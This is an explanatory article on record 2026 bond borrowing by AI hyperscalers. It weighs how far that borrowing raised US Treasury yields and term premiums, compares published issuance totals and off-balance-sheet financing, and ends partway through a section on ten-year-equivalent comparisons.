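# Hyperscaler AI borrowing, US Treasury yields and market liquidity in late 2026

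## What is being asked about AI debt and Treasury yields?

Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centres. Five of them, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, dominate the current building of data centres for artificial intelligence. In 2026 they sold bonds on a record scale to pay for it, and the US government's long-term borrowing costs rose to levels last seen in 2002. By November the financial press was asking two questions about the companies' borrowing. The first was how it affects the government. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?*, a feature in the trade publication Risk.net on 17 November, reported that insurers and pension funds were turning to debt from the tech giants and that experts were debating what that does to interest rates. The second was whether investors can fund the next phase of the AI boom at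 all, which Waters (2026) asked in *Do Markets Have Enough Liquidity to Finance the AI Boom?*, a Financial Times column that the newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic on 12 November.

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) explain in *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that these companies used to pay for investment out of the cash their businesses earned, but the data centres they now plan cost more than that cash can cover. Debt spreads the cost over the long life of the assets without diluting shareholders. In the latest quarterly results that Waters describes, the five had spent $33 billion more than their operations generated.

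The argument about government yields had been running all year. In January Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that competition between corporate and government bond sales could push up yields across the economy, according to City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market*. By September Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), was saying that the hyperscalers were part of the reason borrowing costs were rising, as Roytburg reported in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about the size of the effect. For example, the asset manager TwentyFour Asset Management accepts in *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* that hyperscaler bonds add to the pressure on long-term yields, but does not think they are the source of it.

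### Price, yield and duration

A bond is a promise of fixed payments, usually a small one every six months, called the coupon, and a large one on the final date, called maturity. Because the payments are fixed, a buyer's return can change only if the price does. For example, a bond that will pay $105 in a year earns 5% for someone who buys it for $100 and about 6.1% for someone who buys it for $99. The yield is the annual return for a buyer who pays today's price and holds the bond to maturity. A lower price therefore means a higher yield, so "yields rose" means that investors paid less for bonds.

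A Treasury is a bond issued by the US federal government. The 30-year Treasury that was new in November 2026 made a fairly large move within two weeks. On 13 November it cost $98.47 per $100 of face value and yielded 5.480%, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). On 25 November it cost $102.13 and yielded 5.234%, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). Both pairs of numbers fit a coupon of $5.375 a year. The price rose by 3.7% and the yield fell by about 25 basis points, the unit traders use for hundredths of a percentage point.

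Duration is the approximate percentage fall in a bond's price when its yield rises by one percentage point. The 30-year bond's gain of 3.7% for a quarter-point fall in yield implies a duration of about 15. The ten-year Treasury's duration is just under 8, based on its move on 25 November, when its yield fell 5.6 basis points and its price rose by 14/32 of a dollar, according to Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026). A hundred dollars in the 30-year bond therefore carries about twice the interest-rate risk of a hundred dollars in the ten-year. This matters for counting AI debt because investors bear far more of this risk on a billion dollars of long bonds than on a billion dollars of short ones.

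Life insurers and pension funds often want that risk because they have promised payments twenty or thirty years ahead. When interest rates fall, they must set aside more money today to meet those payments. A bond with a similar duration gains value at the same time and covers the gap. Insurers and pension funds have traditionally used long Treasuries for this purpose, but a 30-year bond from Amazon or Alphabet can also serve it, which is why TwentyFour Asset Management describes the two as competing for the same pool of money.

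The borrowers have their own reason to issue long-term debt. AI chips may need replacing every few years, but the buildings, land and power connections around them can last 20 to 30. Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*, a news analysis on the bank's investor site, points out that companies with such long-lived assets have a strong incentive to lock in a fixed rate for a long time.

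### Why other borrowers pay more than the Treasury

The US government borrows in a currency it issues, so investors see very little chance that it will default. Other borrowers have to offer more, because a lender who could get 5% from the Treasury has no reason to accept 5% from a company that might go bankrupt. The Treasury yield is therefore a floor for other borrowing rates, including mortgage rates. American home loans often have 30-year terms, but lenders tend to price them off the ten-year Treasury because people move or refinance before the term ends.

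A corporate bond's credit spread is its extra yield over a Treasury of similar maturity. If a company borrows at 6% while the matching Treasury yields 5.2%, its spread is 80 basis points. The spread compensates investors mainly for the risk of default, and partly for the fact that a corporate bond is harder to sell. If the Treasury yield rises by half a point and the spread doesn't change, the company pays half a point more to borrow, even though investors don't consider it any riskier. A family taking out a mortgage also pays half a point more, as does the government on its new borrowing.

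Rating agencies sort borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Investment grade is the upper band, from AAA down to BBB minus on S&P's scale, and regulations and internal rules largely confine many insurers and pension funds to it. The biggest hyperscalers are rated well within this band, so they can sell bonds to the same cautious institutions that buy Treasuries. City AM quotes John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson, who thinks a collapse of the AI boom would hurt the hyperscalers' shares but probably leave their credit "very solid".

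A corporate bond's yield consists of the Treasury yield plus a spread. Heavy corporate borrowing ordinarily widens spreads, since issuers have to offer more yield to attract enough buyers. Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street strategist, argued in August that spreads on AI-related bonds had barely widened because demand for them was so strong, and that Treasury yields had risen instead (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) also noted that corporate borrowing costs had barely moved relative to Treasuries.

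Narrow spreads alone do not establish Yardeni's conclusion, because they would look the same if something unrelated, such as inflation, had lifted Treasury yields while investors stayed relaxed about the companies. *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields*, an analysis published by the index provider MSCI in early September 2026, also finds that spreads on many hyperscaler bonds have risen gradually towards ordinary investment-grade levels since issuance accelerated in the autumn of 2025. MSCI argues that AI debt pushes up Treasury yields most when investors see the two as close substitutes, and wider spreads are a sign that investors see them as less alike.

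### What goes into a long-term yield

An investor with money to lend for ten years can buy a ten-year Treasury, or lend for three months at a time and keep renewing. The second option pays whatever short-term rates turn out to be, which the Fed largely controls. So the ten-year yield should be close to the average short-term rate investors expect over the ten years, plus the extra they want for locking in one rate for that long, called the term premium. If investors have to absorb an unusually large supply of long bonds, the term premium is the part of the yield most likely to rise. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists use models or surveys to estimate the average short-term rate investors expect, then subtract that from the yield. Their estimates differ.

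Long and short rates often diverge as a result. *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (Tiarsmith, 2026) described the ten-year yield falling at the end of November 2026 even though the Fed was preparing to raise its short-term rate. The opposite happened on 29 September. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, suggested that one further increase might be enough for the year, and the two-year yield, which closely follows expectations about the Fed, dropped by as much as five basis points. But the 30-year yield rose past 5.61%, its highest since 2002 (The Straits Times, *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002*, 2026; Rao, *US Treasury yields near 25-year highs*, 2026). A higher term premium would explain that combination, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

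The larger rise over 2026 is more informative. From their lows on 27 February to their peaks on 5 October, the ten-year yield rose by 135 basis points and the 30-year by 103, according to Morningstar. If investors had only come to expect short rates to be one percentage point higher for the next three years, the average expected rate would rise by 0.3 points over ten years and 0.1 points over thirty. Expected Fed increases therefore lift the ten-year yield more than the 30-year, as happened, which counts against blaming the year's rise mainly on sales of very long corporate bonds. But in this example the ten-year yield rises three times as much as the 30-year, while it actually rose only about 1.3 times as much. Something else also raised yields at distant horizons, possibly the term premium or a belief that interest rates will stay higher for decades.

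There is a second way to divide the same yield. A lender cares about what the money will buy when it comes back, so a yield has to cover expected inflation and leave something over. What is left is the real yield. It can be read almost directly, because the Treasury also sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. If an ordinary ten-year Treasury yields 5% and an inflation-protected one yields 2.5%, investors are getting a real yield of 2.5% and the other 2.5 points are roughly the inflation they expect. (Only roughly, since part of the gap is a charge for the risk of being wrong about inflation, and inflation-protected bonds are a little harder to trade.)

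The two divisions overlap because each splits the whole yield in a different way, so a term premium and an inflation expectation can't simply be added together. They are useful because the rival explanations for yields in 2026 should affect different components. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times at the end of September listed many of these explanations: oil prices and the war in the Middle East, expected Fed increases, strong business activity, worry about government debt, and heavy sales of corporate bonds. Higher oil prices should show up first in expected inflation. A surge of investment that makes capital scarcer should raise real yields. An oversupply of long bonds should raise the term premium, whoever issued them, and the issuer isn't always an AI company. The corporate bond sale that weighed on Treasuries on 29 September was about $32 billion from Paramount Skydance,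 to fund its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery.

### Two things called liquidity

Waters's question about liquidity concerns how much new debt investors will buy at a price borrowers are willing to pay, which can be called funding capacity. Bond traders more often mean market liquidity, which is how easily someone can sell an existing bond without moving its price. The Fed also uses the word this way. Its May 2026 stability report, as summarised by the law firm Orrick in *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026), found that market liquidity had worsened briefly and then recovered, while Treasury term premiums had risen and corporate bond spreads were still low by historical standards. These are three different measures, and they did not move together that spring.

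Funding capacity depends more on price than on a fixed pot of money. Blakeley (2026), in *The AI boom is running out of credit*, a newsletter sharply critical of the boom, argues that investors will fund a company if they believe in its future profits, and that any doubts show in what they charge. By Blakeley's figures, the highest-rated data-centre bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and close to 7% in mid-November, and bank analysts were warning that such bonds become much harder to sell as yields approach 8%. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by only about 0.7 of a percentage point between the start of the year and late November, so well over half of the increase in data-centre yields came from wider spreads, unless those bonds have very different maturities from the ten-year. Data-centre bonds are a narrower class than the hyperscalers' own bonds, so this doesn't contradict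 what Yardeni saw in August, but by November at least some AI borrowers were paying a much larger premium over Treasury yields than at the start of the year.

The government also depends on funding capacity. According to The Straits Times, Michael Cloherty, a strategist at CIBC Capital Markets, thought in late September that long Treasuries looked cheap by historical standards, but said the big buyers one would expect at such prices had been "absent" for more than a month. The newspaper also reported that strategists at Citigroup spoke of a "light buyer's strike". Neither Cloherty nor the Citigroup strategists were saying that Treasuries had become hard to trade.

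A market can have ample funding capacity but poor liquidity, or the reverse. An insurer that buys a 30-year Meta bond and holds it until 2056 adds to funding capacity, and Meta gets its money. But that bond is effectively off the market, and if such investors buy enough of an issue, the few holders who later want to sell may find hardly any trading and no recent price to use as a guide. Hedge funds that trade every day keep prices current and make it easy to sell, but they may not intend to own the debt for long. Liquidity also affects funding when a new bond is sold, because a buyer who doubts that the bond can be resold will ask for a higher yield.

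## How much have the AI companies borrowed, and for how long?

The five hyperscalers had probably sold between $250 billion and $300 billion of bonds in 2026 by the end of November. Borrowing for AI by all companies had passed $680 billion by the end of October. Published totals for the year range from $160 billion to more than $680 billion, mostly because they cover different companies, currencies, types of debt and end dates.

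### Reconciling the totals

The lowest total comes from AMRO, a Singapore research office that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. According to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026), the five hyperscalers issued about $160 billion of dollar debt in the first three quarters. TwentyFour Asset Management counts over $180 billion in dollar bonds, but includes a sixth company, SpaceX, which also has an AI business. SpaceX's bonds probably explain most of the difference.

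Both totals leave out borrowing in other currencies, which is substantial. Reuters counted almost $220 billion in all currencies from Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone by mid-August. That is $60 billion more than AMRO's total, which covers more companies and a longer period. The true gap is larger because AMRO's figure also includes Oracle's bonds. Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026) puts the two companies' bond sales in the first half of the year at about €17.5 billion and 6.3 billion Swiss francs, or very roughly $28 billion together. Alphabet also borrowed in sterling, yen, and Canadian and Australian dollars. These sales explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, as Reuters may also have counted some kinds of debt that AMRO did not.

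EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), published on 28 November, gives the most recent figure for all five companies, a range of $228 billion to $296 billion. The bottom of this range is hard to reconcile with the Reuters count. If three of the companies had already sold almost $220 billion by mid-August, $228 billion leaves only about $8 billion for everything Oracle sold all year and everything any of the five sold in the autumn. The low figure may cover only dollar bonds. For all currencies, the upper part of the range is more believable, although some of the estimates behind it may be projections for the full year.

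Wider counts include companies that are not hyperscalers. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported in early June that, by Morgan Stanley's estimate, Meta, Oracle and other technology companies had already raised $250 billion worldwide. The largest total comes from the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of 13 November, which has a new section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that debt issuance tied to what the Fed calls "advanced computing" had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The report's data end on 28 October, so the total omits at least a month of borrowing before the end of November.

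The Fed also counted more kinds of debt. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, lists structured credit and project finance alongside ordinary corporate debt in its summary of the report. Structured credit means securities backed by a pool of loans or leases, and project finance is lending repaid from the income of a single project, such as a data centre. EconoTimes reports that the Fed included public deals and Rule 144A securities but left out Section 4(a)(2) placements. A company sells Rule 144A securities without a public offering, but large institutions can trade them with each other. In a Section 4(a)(2) placement, the borrower negotiates directly with a few investors, and outsiders may never learn the terms.

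EconoTimes reports both the Fed's figure and a separate estimate of $599 billion for AI-related debt in 2026, which it attributes only to the market. Since nobody has published the definition behind the $599 billion, it deserves less weight than the Fed's total. It isn't necessarily a subset of that total, because the two may cover different borrowers and different private deals.

| Who counted | Issuers | Currencies | Instruments | Cut-off | Total |
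|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMRO, in Newsroom America | Five hyperscalers | Dollars | Debt issues | End of September | About $160bn |
| TwentyFour Asset Management | The five plus SpaceX | Dollars | Bonds | Undated, August or later | Over $180bn |
| Reuters | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | All | Debt issues | Mid-August | Almost $220bn |
| Unnamed, in EconoTimes | Five hyperscalers | Unspecified | Bonds | Late November | $228bn–$296bn |
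| Morgan Stanley, in BNN Bloomberg | Technology companies | All | Debt of several kinds | Early June | $250bn |
| Unnamed, in EconoTimes | AI-related borrowers | Unspecified | Debt of several kinds | Late November | $599bn |
| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | All borrowers tied to advanced computing | Unspecified | Public and Rule 144A debt, including structured credit | October | Over $680bn |

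A rough check suggests that the Fed's total is plausible. Lichtenberg reports that advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade bonds that non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. EconoTimes puts investment-grade AI bonds at about $368 billion. If both are right, non-financial companies issued about $1.2 trillion of investment-grade bonds. That fits with Euronext's *Banks get creative and look further afield* (2026), which reported that bankers thought the whole investment-grade market, banks included, might pass $2 trillion for the first time. The $368 billion is a little over half of the Fed's $680 billion, so the rest seems to be riskier bonds and more complicated kinds of debt.

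All these totals measure new borrowing during a year. The Fed estimates the total outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion for public debt tied to advanced computing. In a speech on 16 November, Fed governor Michael Barr said he expected the seven largest AI firms (the five hyperscalers plus the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom) to have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year. The $800 billion includes money borrowed for purposes other than AI, and the $1.1 trillion includes debt from smaller companies. The two figures overlap, so adding them would count a lot of debt twice.

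A company's new bond issuance can also exceed the new money it raises. In a bond exchange, investors trade old bonds for new ones, and the company may raise little or no cash. Microsoft carried out two exchanges between January 2023 and October 2026, and AMRO excluded them from its study of how markets react to bond sales.

### The increase since 2025

Hyperscalers had issued $121 billion of debt in 2025 by mid-November, according to Bank of America credit strategists cited in The DESK's *BofA: deluge of hyperscaler issuance steady at US$100bn in 2026* (2025). The DESK gives $28 billion as the figure for 2024, while AllMind, a financial news aggregator, describes the same $28 billion as a five-year average. Either way, issuance in 2025 was more than four times the earlier level.

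According to AllMind, the $121 billion includes $27 billion for Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which Meta financed through a separate company. Without it, the total is $94 billion in ten and a half months, or about $9 billion a month. AMRO's $160 billion in nine months is about $18 billion a month, so the pace roughly doubled. The comparison with 2026 isn't exact, because Bank of America may have included some foreign-currency bonds. Much of the 2025 issuance came after the start of September, so by the end of that year the companies were borrowing much faster than $9 billion a month.

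Bank of America's strategists expected the five companies to borrow about another $100 billion in 2026. By the end of September, the companies had borrowed 60% more than that in dollar bonds alone.

### How long the bonds run

The average maturity of the $160 billion in AMRO's sample is 16.5 years, weighted by the size of each issue. That is long for corporate debt, but few of the bonds have maturities close to that average. TwentyFour Asset Management finds that 41% of hyperscaler issuance in 2025 and 2026 runs beyond 15 years, including 31.2% that runs beyond 26 years. If the bonds of more than 26 years average 35 years and those between 15 and 26 average 20, the remaining 59% would need to average only about six years to produce AMRO's 16.5. This is a rough estimate because the two samples differ, but it suggests that the companies sell many notes of fairly ordinary length alongside a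 large block of very long bonds.

In the ICE BofA US Corporate Index, a standard list of investment-grade dollar bonds, only 16% of the debt matures in more than 15 years and 13% in more than 26. Some of this difference arises because the hyperscalers' bonds are nearly all new, while the index includes bonds that companies sold long ago. A 30-year bond from 2010, for example, now has 14 years left. A comparison with other companies' new bonds would be fairer and would probably show a smaller gap, but age alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

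Amazon has sold dollar bonds that mature as late as 2076, and the longest from Meta and Oracle mature in 2066. Alphabet sold a £1 billion bond that matures in 2126, the first 100-year bond from a technology company since Motorola's in 1997. TwentyFour thinks Alphabet borrowed in sterling to get a longer loan rather than a larger one, since Britain is one of the few places where investors regularly buy 100-year corporate debt.

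Microsoft's bonds have much shorter maturities than those of the other four hyperscalers, and TwentyFour describes it as the only one that has not yet turned to long-term bonds to fund its 2026 and 2027 investment. If Microsoft starts to borrow as the others do, the supply of long bonds could grow even without more borrowing by the other four.

### Long-lived buildings and short-lived chips

The usual argument for long bonds is that they match the life of the buildings they pay for. A company that funds a 30-year data centre with five-year notes has to refinance five times, each time at whatever rate investors then demand, and one of those dates could fall in a financial crisis. With a 30-year bond, the company knows its interest bill from the start and repays no principal until the end of the building's expected life.

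Companies usually pay higher interest on long bonds than on short ones, but TwentyFour argues that the hyperscalers can easily afford it. It compares borrowing costs of 5.5% to 7% with a 20-year average return on invested capital of 17.75%. The companies earned most of that return from older businesses such as search, advertising and software, so it is a poor guide to what new AI data centres will earn, which could be much less. The comparison is better evidence that the companies can keep paying interest even if the data centres disappoint.

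TwentyFour also observes that the companies have kept borrowing despite higher Treasury yields and credit spreads about 30 basis points wider. This matters for the Treasury market because higher yields normally discourage some borrowers, which limits the supply of bonds. If the hyperscalers are not very sensitive to borrowing costs, higher yields will limit that supply less.

The case for long debt is much weaker when the money buys chips and servers, which usually make up more than half the cost of an AI data centre. For example, a company that bought $10 billion of chips with a 40-year bond at 6% would pay $600 million a year in interest and then repay the $10 billion at the end, but it might retire the chips after five or six years. Unless it had earned back their cost by then, it would need to borrow again to replace them while still paying for the old ones.

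Money inside a company is interchangeable, so nobody can say which bond paid for which chip. Judging by the totals, though, hyperscalers as a group don't seem to be funding chips mainly with very long debt. TwentyFour expects them to invest more than $750 billion in 2026. If they sold about $270 billion of bonds and 41% of that amount had maturities over 15 years, their long bonds came to about $110 billion, or 15% of the investment. Buildings, land and power connections cost more than that, so the companies could have paid for all their chips from cash flow and shorter debt.

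Mismatched maturities are also less dangerous for a hyperscaler than for a smaller borrower. Alphabet repays its bonds from the earnings of the whole company, whatever happens to a particular data centre. A borrower whose only income is rent from one data centre depends on that rent to repay its debt, and hyperscalers now raise a lot of money through such borrowers.

### Borrowing through separate companies

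*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a short analysis in the March 2026 BIS Quarterly Review, describes the usual arrangement. Suppose a hyperscaler wants to use a $10 billion data centre but doesn't want to borrow the money itself. It forms a joint venture with outside investors, often including a private credit firm, which lends directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds. The venture is a separate company that will own the data centre. The partners put in perhaps $2 billion, most of it from the outside investors, and the hyperscaler keeps a minority stake.

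The venture then borrows the other $8 billion, usually by selling debt privately to credit funds and other large institutions. To persuade them to lend, the hyperscaler signs a long lease or promises to buy the data centre's computing capacity for many years. The venture uses the rent to pay its lenders.

The lenders still face a risk if the hyperscaler can leave before the venture has repaid them, because another tenant might pay far less for a specialised building. The hyperscaler may therefore add a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to cover some or all of the shortfall if the building is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. Because a highly rated company backs both the rent and the guarantee, the venture's debt can sometimes qualify as investment grade.

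The hyperscaler gets its data centre without the $8 billion appearing as debt in its accounts. It owns only a minority of the venture, and if it also lacks control under the accounting rules, it doesn't report the venture's borrowing as its own. It records a liability for the lease only once the lease begins, and for the guarantee only under certain conditions. Meta has recorded nothing for its guarantee in Louisiana because it considers payment "not probable", according to company filings cited in *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler has taken on obligations that work much like debt.

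Most counts miss this joint-venture debt because the borrower is the venture, so the debt doesn't appear among the bonds of Meta or Oracle. The Fed's $680 billion figure also leaves it out if the venture borrows through a Section 4(a)(2) placement. However, the Fed does include ventures that sell Rule 144A securities, and Bank of America included Meta's $27 billion in its total for 2025. As a result, debt for the same data centre can be included in one published total but not another.

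The seven largest AI firms also have a much larger amount, more than $3 trillion by the Fed's estimate, in commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt. These commitments are easy to mistake for hidden debt. Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter, rebuilt the figure from the companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. This included $1.14 trillion in rent on leases that had not yet begun, $1.93 trillion in contracts to buy things such as chips and energy, and only $115 billion, or about 4%, in guarantees for other companies. The total is about $110 billion higher than the newsletter's reading of the Fed's chart, which is close enough to make the breakdown credible.

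In August, after the period those filings cover, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at a data-centre campus in Ohio. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that this brings guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total. Nvidia would pay only if tenants became insolvent or failed to pay, and the maximum falls over 20 years.

Adding the $3 trillion to the companies' debt would greatly exaggerate what they owe today. The Fed added up future payments at face value, so a lease at $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, although its value today would be about $11.5 billion at an interest rate of 6%. The Fed warns that the figure is not directly comparable with debt. The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure, including their debt, at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes. The Fed's $3 trillion and Barr's $800 billion add up to nearly the same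 amount, so the two central banks may be measuring much the same thing.

Debt and other commitments affect Treasury yields differently. If a pension fund buys the joint venture's debt, it has less money for long Treasuries, just as if it had bought a Meta bond. An order for chips has no such effect, because no investor has to buy it. But some of these commitments lead to more borrowing later, since developers and suppliers use the hyperscalers' leases and orders to raise loans. AMRO's $160 billion therefore understates the long-term debt investors have to absorb, though by far less than $3 trillion.

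### Comparing AI debt with Treasury borrowing

AMRO compares its $160 billion total for the companies with the $800 billion that the Treasury raised from 10-, 20- and 30-year securities over the same nine months. The companies' total was one-fifth of the government's. Both figures are gross issuance, which counts all the bonds sold, including those that replaced older ones. Comparing gross issuance is a sensible way to measure how much competition the Treasury faces when it sells long bonds.

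The comparison is imperfect because the $160 billion includes the companies' shorter notes, while the $800 billion leaves out the Treasury's. If 41% of the companies' bonds ran beyond 15 years, about $66 billion competed directly with 20- and 30-year Treasuries. Those two maturities made up a little under half of the Treasury's 10-, 20- and 30-year auctions in 2025. If the mix was similar in 2026, the companies sold about 17% as much very long debt as the government did. AMRO's figure of one-fifth is therefore a reasonable summary, even though it mixes maturities.

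Gross issuance would be a very poor guide if it covered all Treasuries. The government sells tens of trillions of dollars of securities a year, mostly bills that mature within 12 months, so the total counts the same borrowing several times over. Any company's bonds look tiny beside that total, but the difference mostly reflects how often the Treasury renews its short-term debt.

Net issuance, which subtracts repayments, measures how much of the world's savings each borrower is taking. For the government it is close to the budget deficit, which TwentyFour puts well above 6% of GDP. In an economy of a little over $30 trillion, that means about $2 trillion a year, or $1.5 trillion in nine months. AMRO's $160 billion is about 11% of the nine-month figure. The Fed's broader $680 billion is about 40% of the government's net borrowing over ten months, which makes AI borrowing a large new claim on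 savings. The 40% is probably too high, though, because some AI borrowers used part of the $680 billion to repay older debt.

The $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing equals only about 3% of the US national debt, which has just passed $40 trillion. But investors have had to absorb much of that $1.1 trillion quickly, since more than $680 billion of borrowing came in the first ten months of 2026.

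Net issuance is also an imperfect measure of pressure on long-term yields, because it ignores the maturity of the debt. A ten-year Treasury carries almost no interest-rate risk in its last month. If the government repays it and sells a new ten-year bond of the same size, net issuance is zero, but investors have taken on a lot of new risk. In August the Treasury responded to a jump in the 30-year yield by expanding its buybacks of long bonds. If it pays for them with short-term bills, it removes interest-rate risk from the market without reducing its debt. To compare the pressure on long-term yields, economists therefore adjust both corporate and government bonds for duration, usually by converting them into ten-year equivalents.

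## How can corporate borrowing raise the government's borrowing cost?

A pension fund that spends $100 million on a Meta bond can't spend that money on a Treasury. In an August Fortune article, *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, Ma (2026) called this "reverse crowding". Crowding out means that one borrower's demand for funds raises the cost of funds for others. Economists have usually worried about government borrowing raising companies' costs, but here companies' borrowing would raise the government's costs.

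The argument is right about the pension fund but leaves out where the money goes next. Meta pays it to builders, chip makers and power companies, and some of them will lend it out again. But a chip maker with $100 million to park for a few months will probably buy short-term Treasury bills, so it won't replace the pension fund as a buyer of 30-year Treasuries. Long-term yields can therefore rise even when investors have plenty of cash, because few of them are willing to take the risk of a 30-year bond.

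Buyers of AI debt may make room for it by buying less of something other than Treasuries. In January, when forecasts for investment-grade issuance in 2026 ran as high as $2.25 trillion, Torsten Slok of Apollo asked whether the buyers would cut their purchases of Treasuries or of mortgages (Fortune, 2026). If they cut back on mortgages, home buyers would pay more to borrow, while the government's borrowing cost would hardly change.

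### Why more long bonds raise the term premium

Economists usually study this with a preferred-habitat model, in which some investors stick to particular maturities. Vayanos and Vila (2021) set out the standard version in *A Preferred-Habitat Model of the Term Structure of Interest Rates*. In their model, pension funds want long bonds, money-market funds want very short ones, and traders will hold any maturity if the expected profit is high enough.

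If governments and companies sell more long bonds than pension funds and insurers want, traders have to hold the rest. Traders buy the bonds with short-term borrowing, so they lose money if short-term rates rise. The more bonds they own, the more they would lose from the same rise in rates, so they demand a lower price, which means a higher yield. This increase in yield is a rise in the term premium.

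After 2004, a pension reform required British funds to value their promises using long-term bond yields, and they bought large quantities of long bonds to protect themselves. Over the following years, the 30-year yield fell as much as 80 basis points below the ten-year yield. AI companies are instead adding to the supply of long bonds, which should push the 30-year yield up relative to the ten-year yield.

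Greenwood, Hanson and Vayanos (2024), in *Supply and Demand and the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, derive a relation that fits on one line:

**extra return on a bond = D × a × σ² × Q**

- D is the percentage fall in the bond's price when the short-term rate rises by one point.
- a is the traders' aversion to risk.
- σ² is the variance of the short-term rate, which measures how unpredictable it is.
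- Q is the total interest-rate risk the traders hold. To find it, multiply the value of each bond they own by that bond's D, then add up the results.

The extra return is what traders expect to earn over the next period beyond the short-term rate. The term premium is the average of this extra return over the bond's life.

For example, suppose the traders hold $1 trillion of ten-year bonds and the ten-year term premium is 60 basis points. If AI companies sell another $100 billion of ten-year bonds and the traders have to hold all of them, Q rises by 10%, so the term premium also rises by 10%, to 66 basis points. If short-term rates became twice as volatile, their variance would be four times as large, and the extra $100 billion would add 24 basis points instead of 6.

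Q is all the bonds that issuers sell, minus those that pension funds and similar investors want to hold. If an insurer buys an Amazon bond on top of the Treasuries it already planned to buy, the traders have nothing extra to hold and the term premium needn't change. If the insurer buys the Amazon bond instead of a Treasury, the traders have to hold the Treasury, and Q rises by as much as if they had bought the Amazon bond themselves.

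In the simplest version of the model, yields depend on the total risk traders hold, whichever maturities it comes from. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of a government that sells more ten-year bonds and cuts its sales of three-year bonds by the same amount. Because ten-year bonds are riskier, traders end up with more risk, and even the three-year yield rises. By the same logic, a 40-year bond from Amazon can raise the ten-year Treasury yield, and mortgage rates with it. When the model also includes unpredictable changes in supply and demand, the effects are stronger at maturities close to those of the new bonds.

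The effect on yields also depends on how long investors expect the extra supply to last. A lasting increase raises the longest yields most, while a temporary one can affect intermediate yields most. TwentyFour Asset Management thinks AI investment is unlikely to peak before 2028, so AI companies may keep issuing long bonds for some time.

### How well the model fits government debt

The evidence for the model comes mainly from government bonds. In *Bond Supply and Excess Bond Returns*, Greenwood and Vayanos (2013) find that, after controlling for the short-term rate, yields tend to be higher when government debt is larger relative to the economy and has a longer maturity. Investors also tend to earn higher bond returns afterwards, as they should if they are being paid to carry more risk.

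Two different methods give similar estimates of the effect. Vayanos and Vila fit their model to past bond yields and trading volumes, and estimate that central bank purchases worth 12% of GDP lower the ten-year yield by 25 to 30 basis points, or a little over 2 for each 1% of GDP. *Treasury Supply Shocks* (Bi, Phillot and Zubairy, 2026) examines how Treasury futures move in the 30 minutes around auction announcements, and finds that news that adds 1% of GDP to government debt over two years raises the ten-year yield by 1.7 basis points immediately and 2.8 at the peak.

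One per cent of US GDP is a little over $300 billion, roughly the value of the bonds the five hyperscalers sold in 2026, so these estimates suggest an effect of a few basis points. Other evidence suggests larger effects. Greenwood and colleagues cite a study that found the Fed's announcements of bond purchases between 2008 and 2010 lowered the ten-year yield by a total of 91 basis points. But those announcements probably also convinced investors that the Fed would keep short-term rates low, which would have reduced yields even without purchases.

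A dollar of AI debt could raise Treasury yields by less or more than a dollar of government debt. Investors accept a lower yield on Treasuries partly because they are so safe and easy to trade. Bi and colleagues find that this yield advantage shrinks when the government issues more Treasuries, which adds to the rise in yields. AI bonds don't make Treasuries less scarce, so they should have a smaller effect for the same amount of interest-rate risk. But many AI bonds have very long maturities and carry more of that risk per dollar than most Treasuries.

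The effect also depends on whether the same traders hold both corporate bonds and Treasuries. Bi and colleagues assume that they do, so a trader who takes on more corporate bonds wants a higher return on Treasuries too. If specialists in corporate debt bought all the AI bonds and stayed out of the Treasury market, credit spreads would rise instead. In practice, specialists often hedge with Treasuries or swaps, which connects the two markets.

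### Counting AI debt in ten-year equivalents

To compare different bonds, traders convert them into the amount of ten-year Treasuries with the same interest-rate risk:

**ten-year equivalent = amount × (the bond's duration ÷ the ten-year Treasury's duration)**

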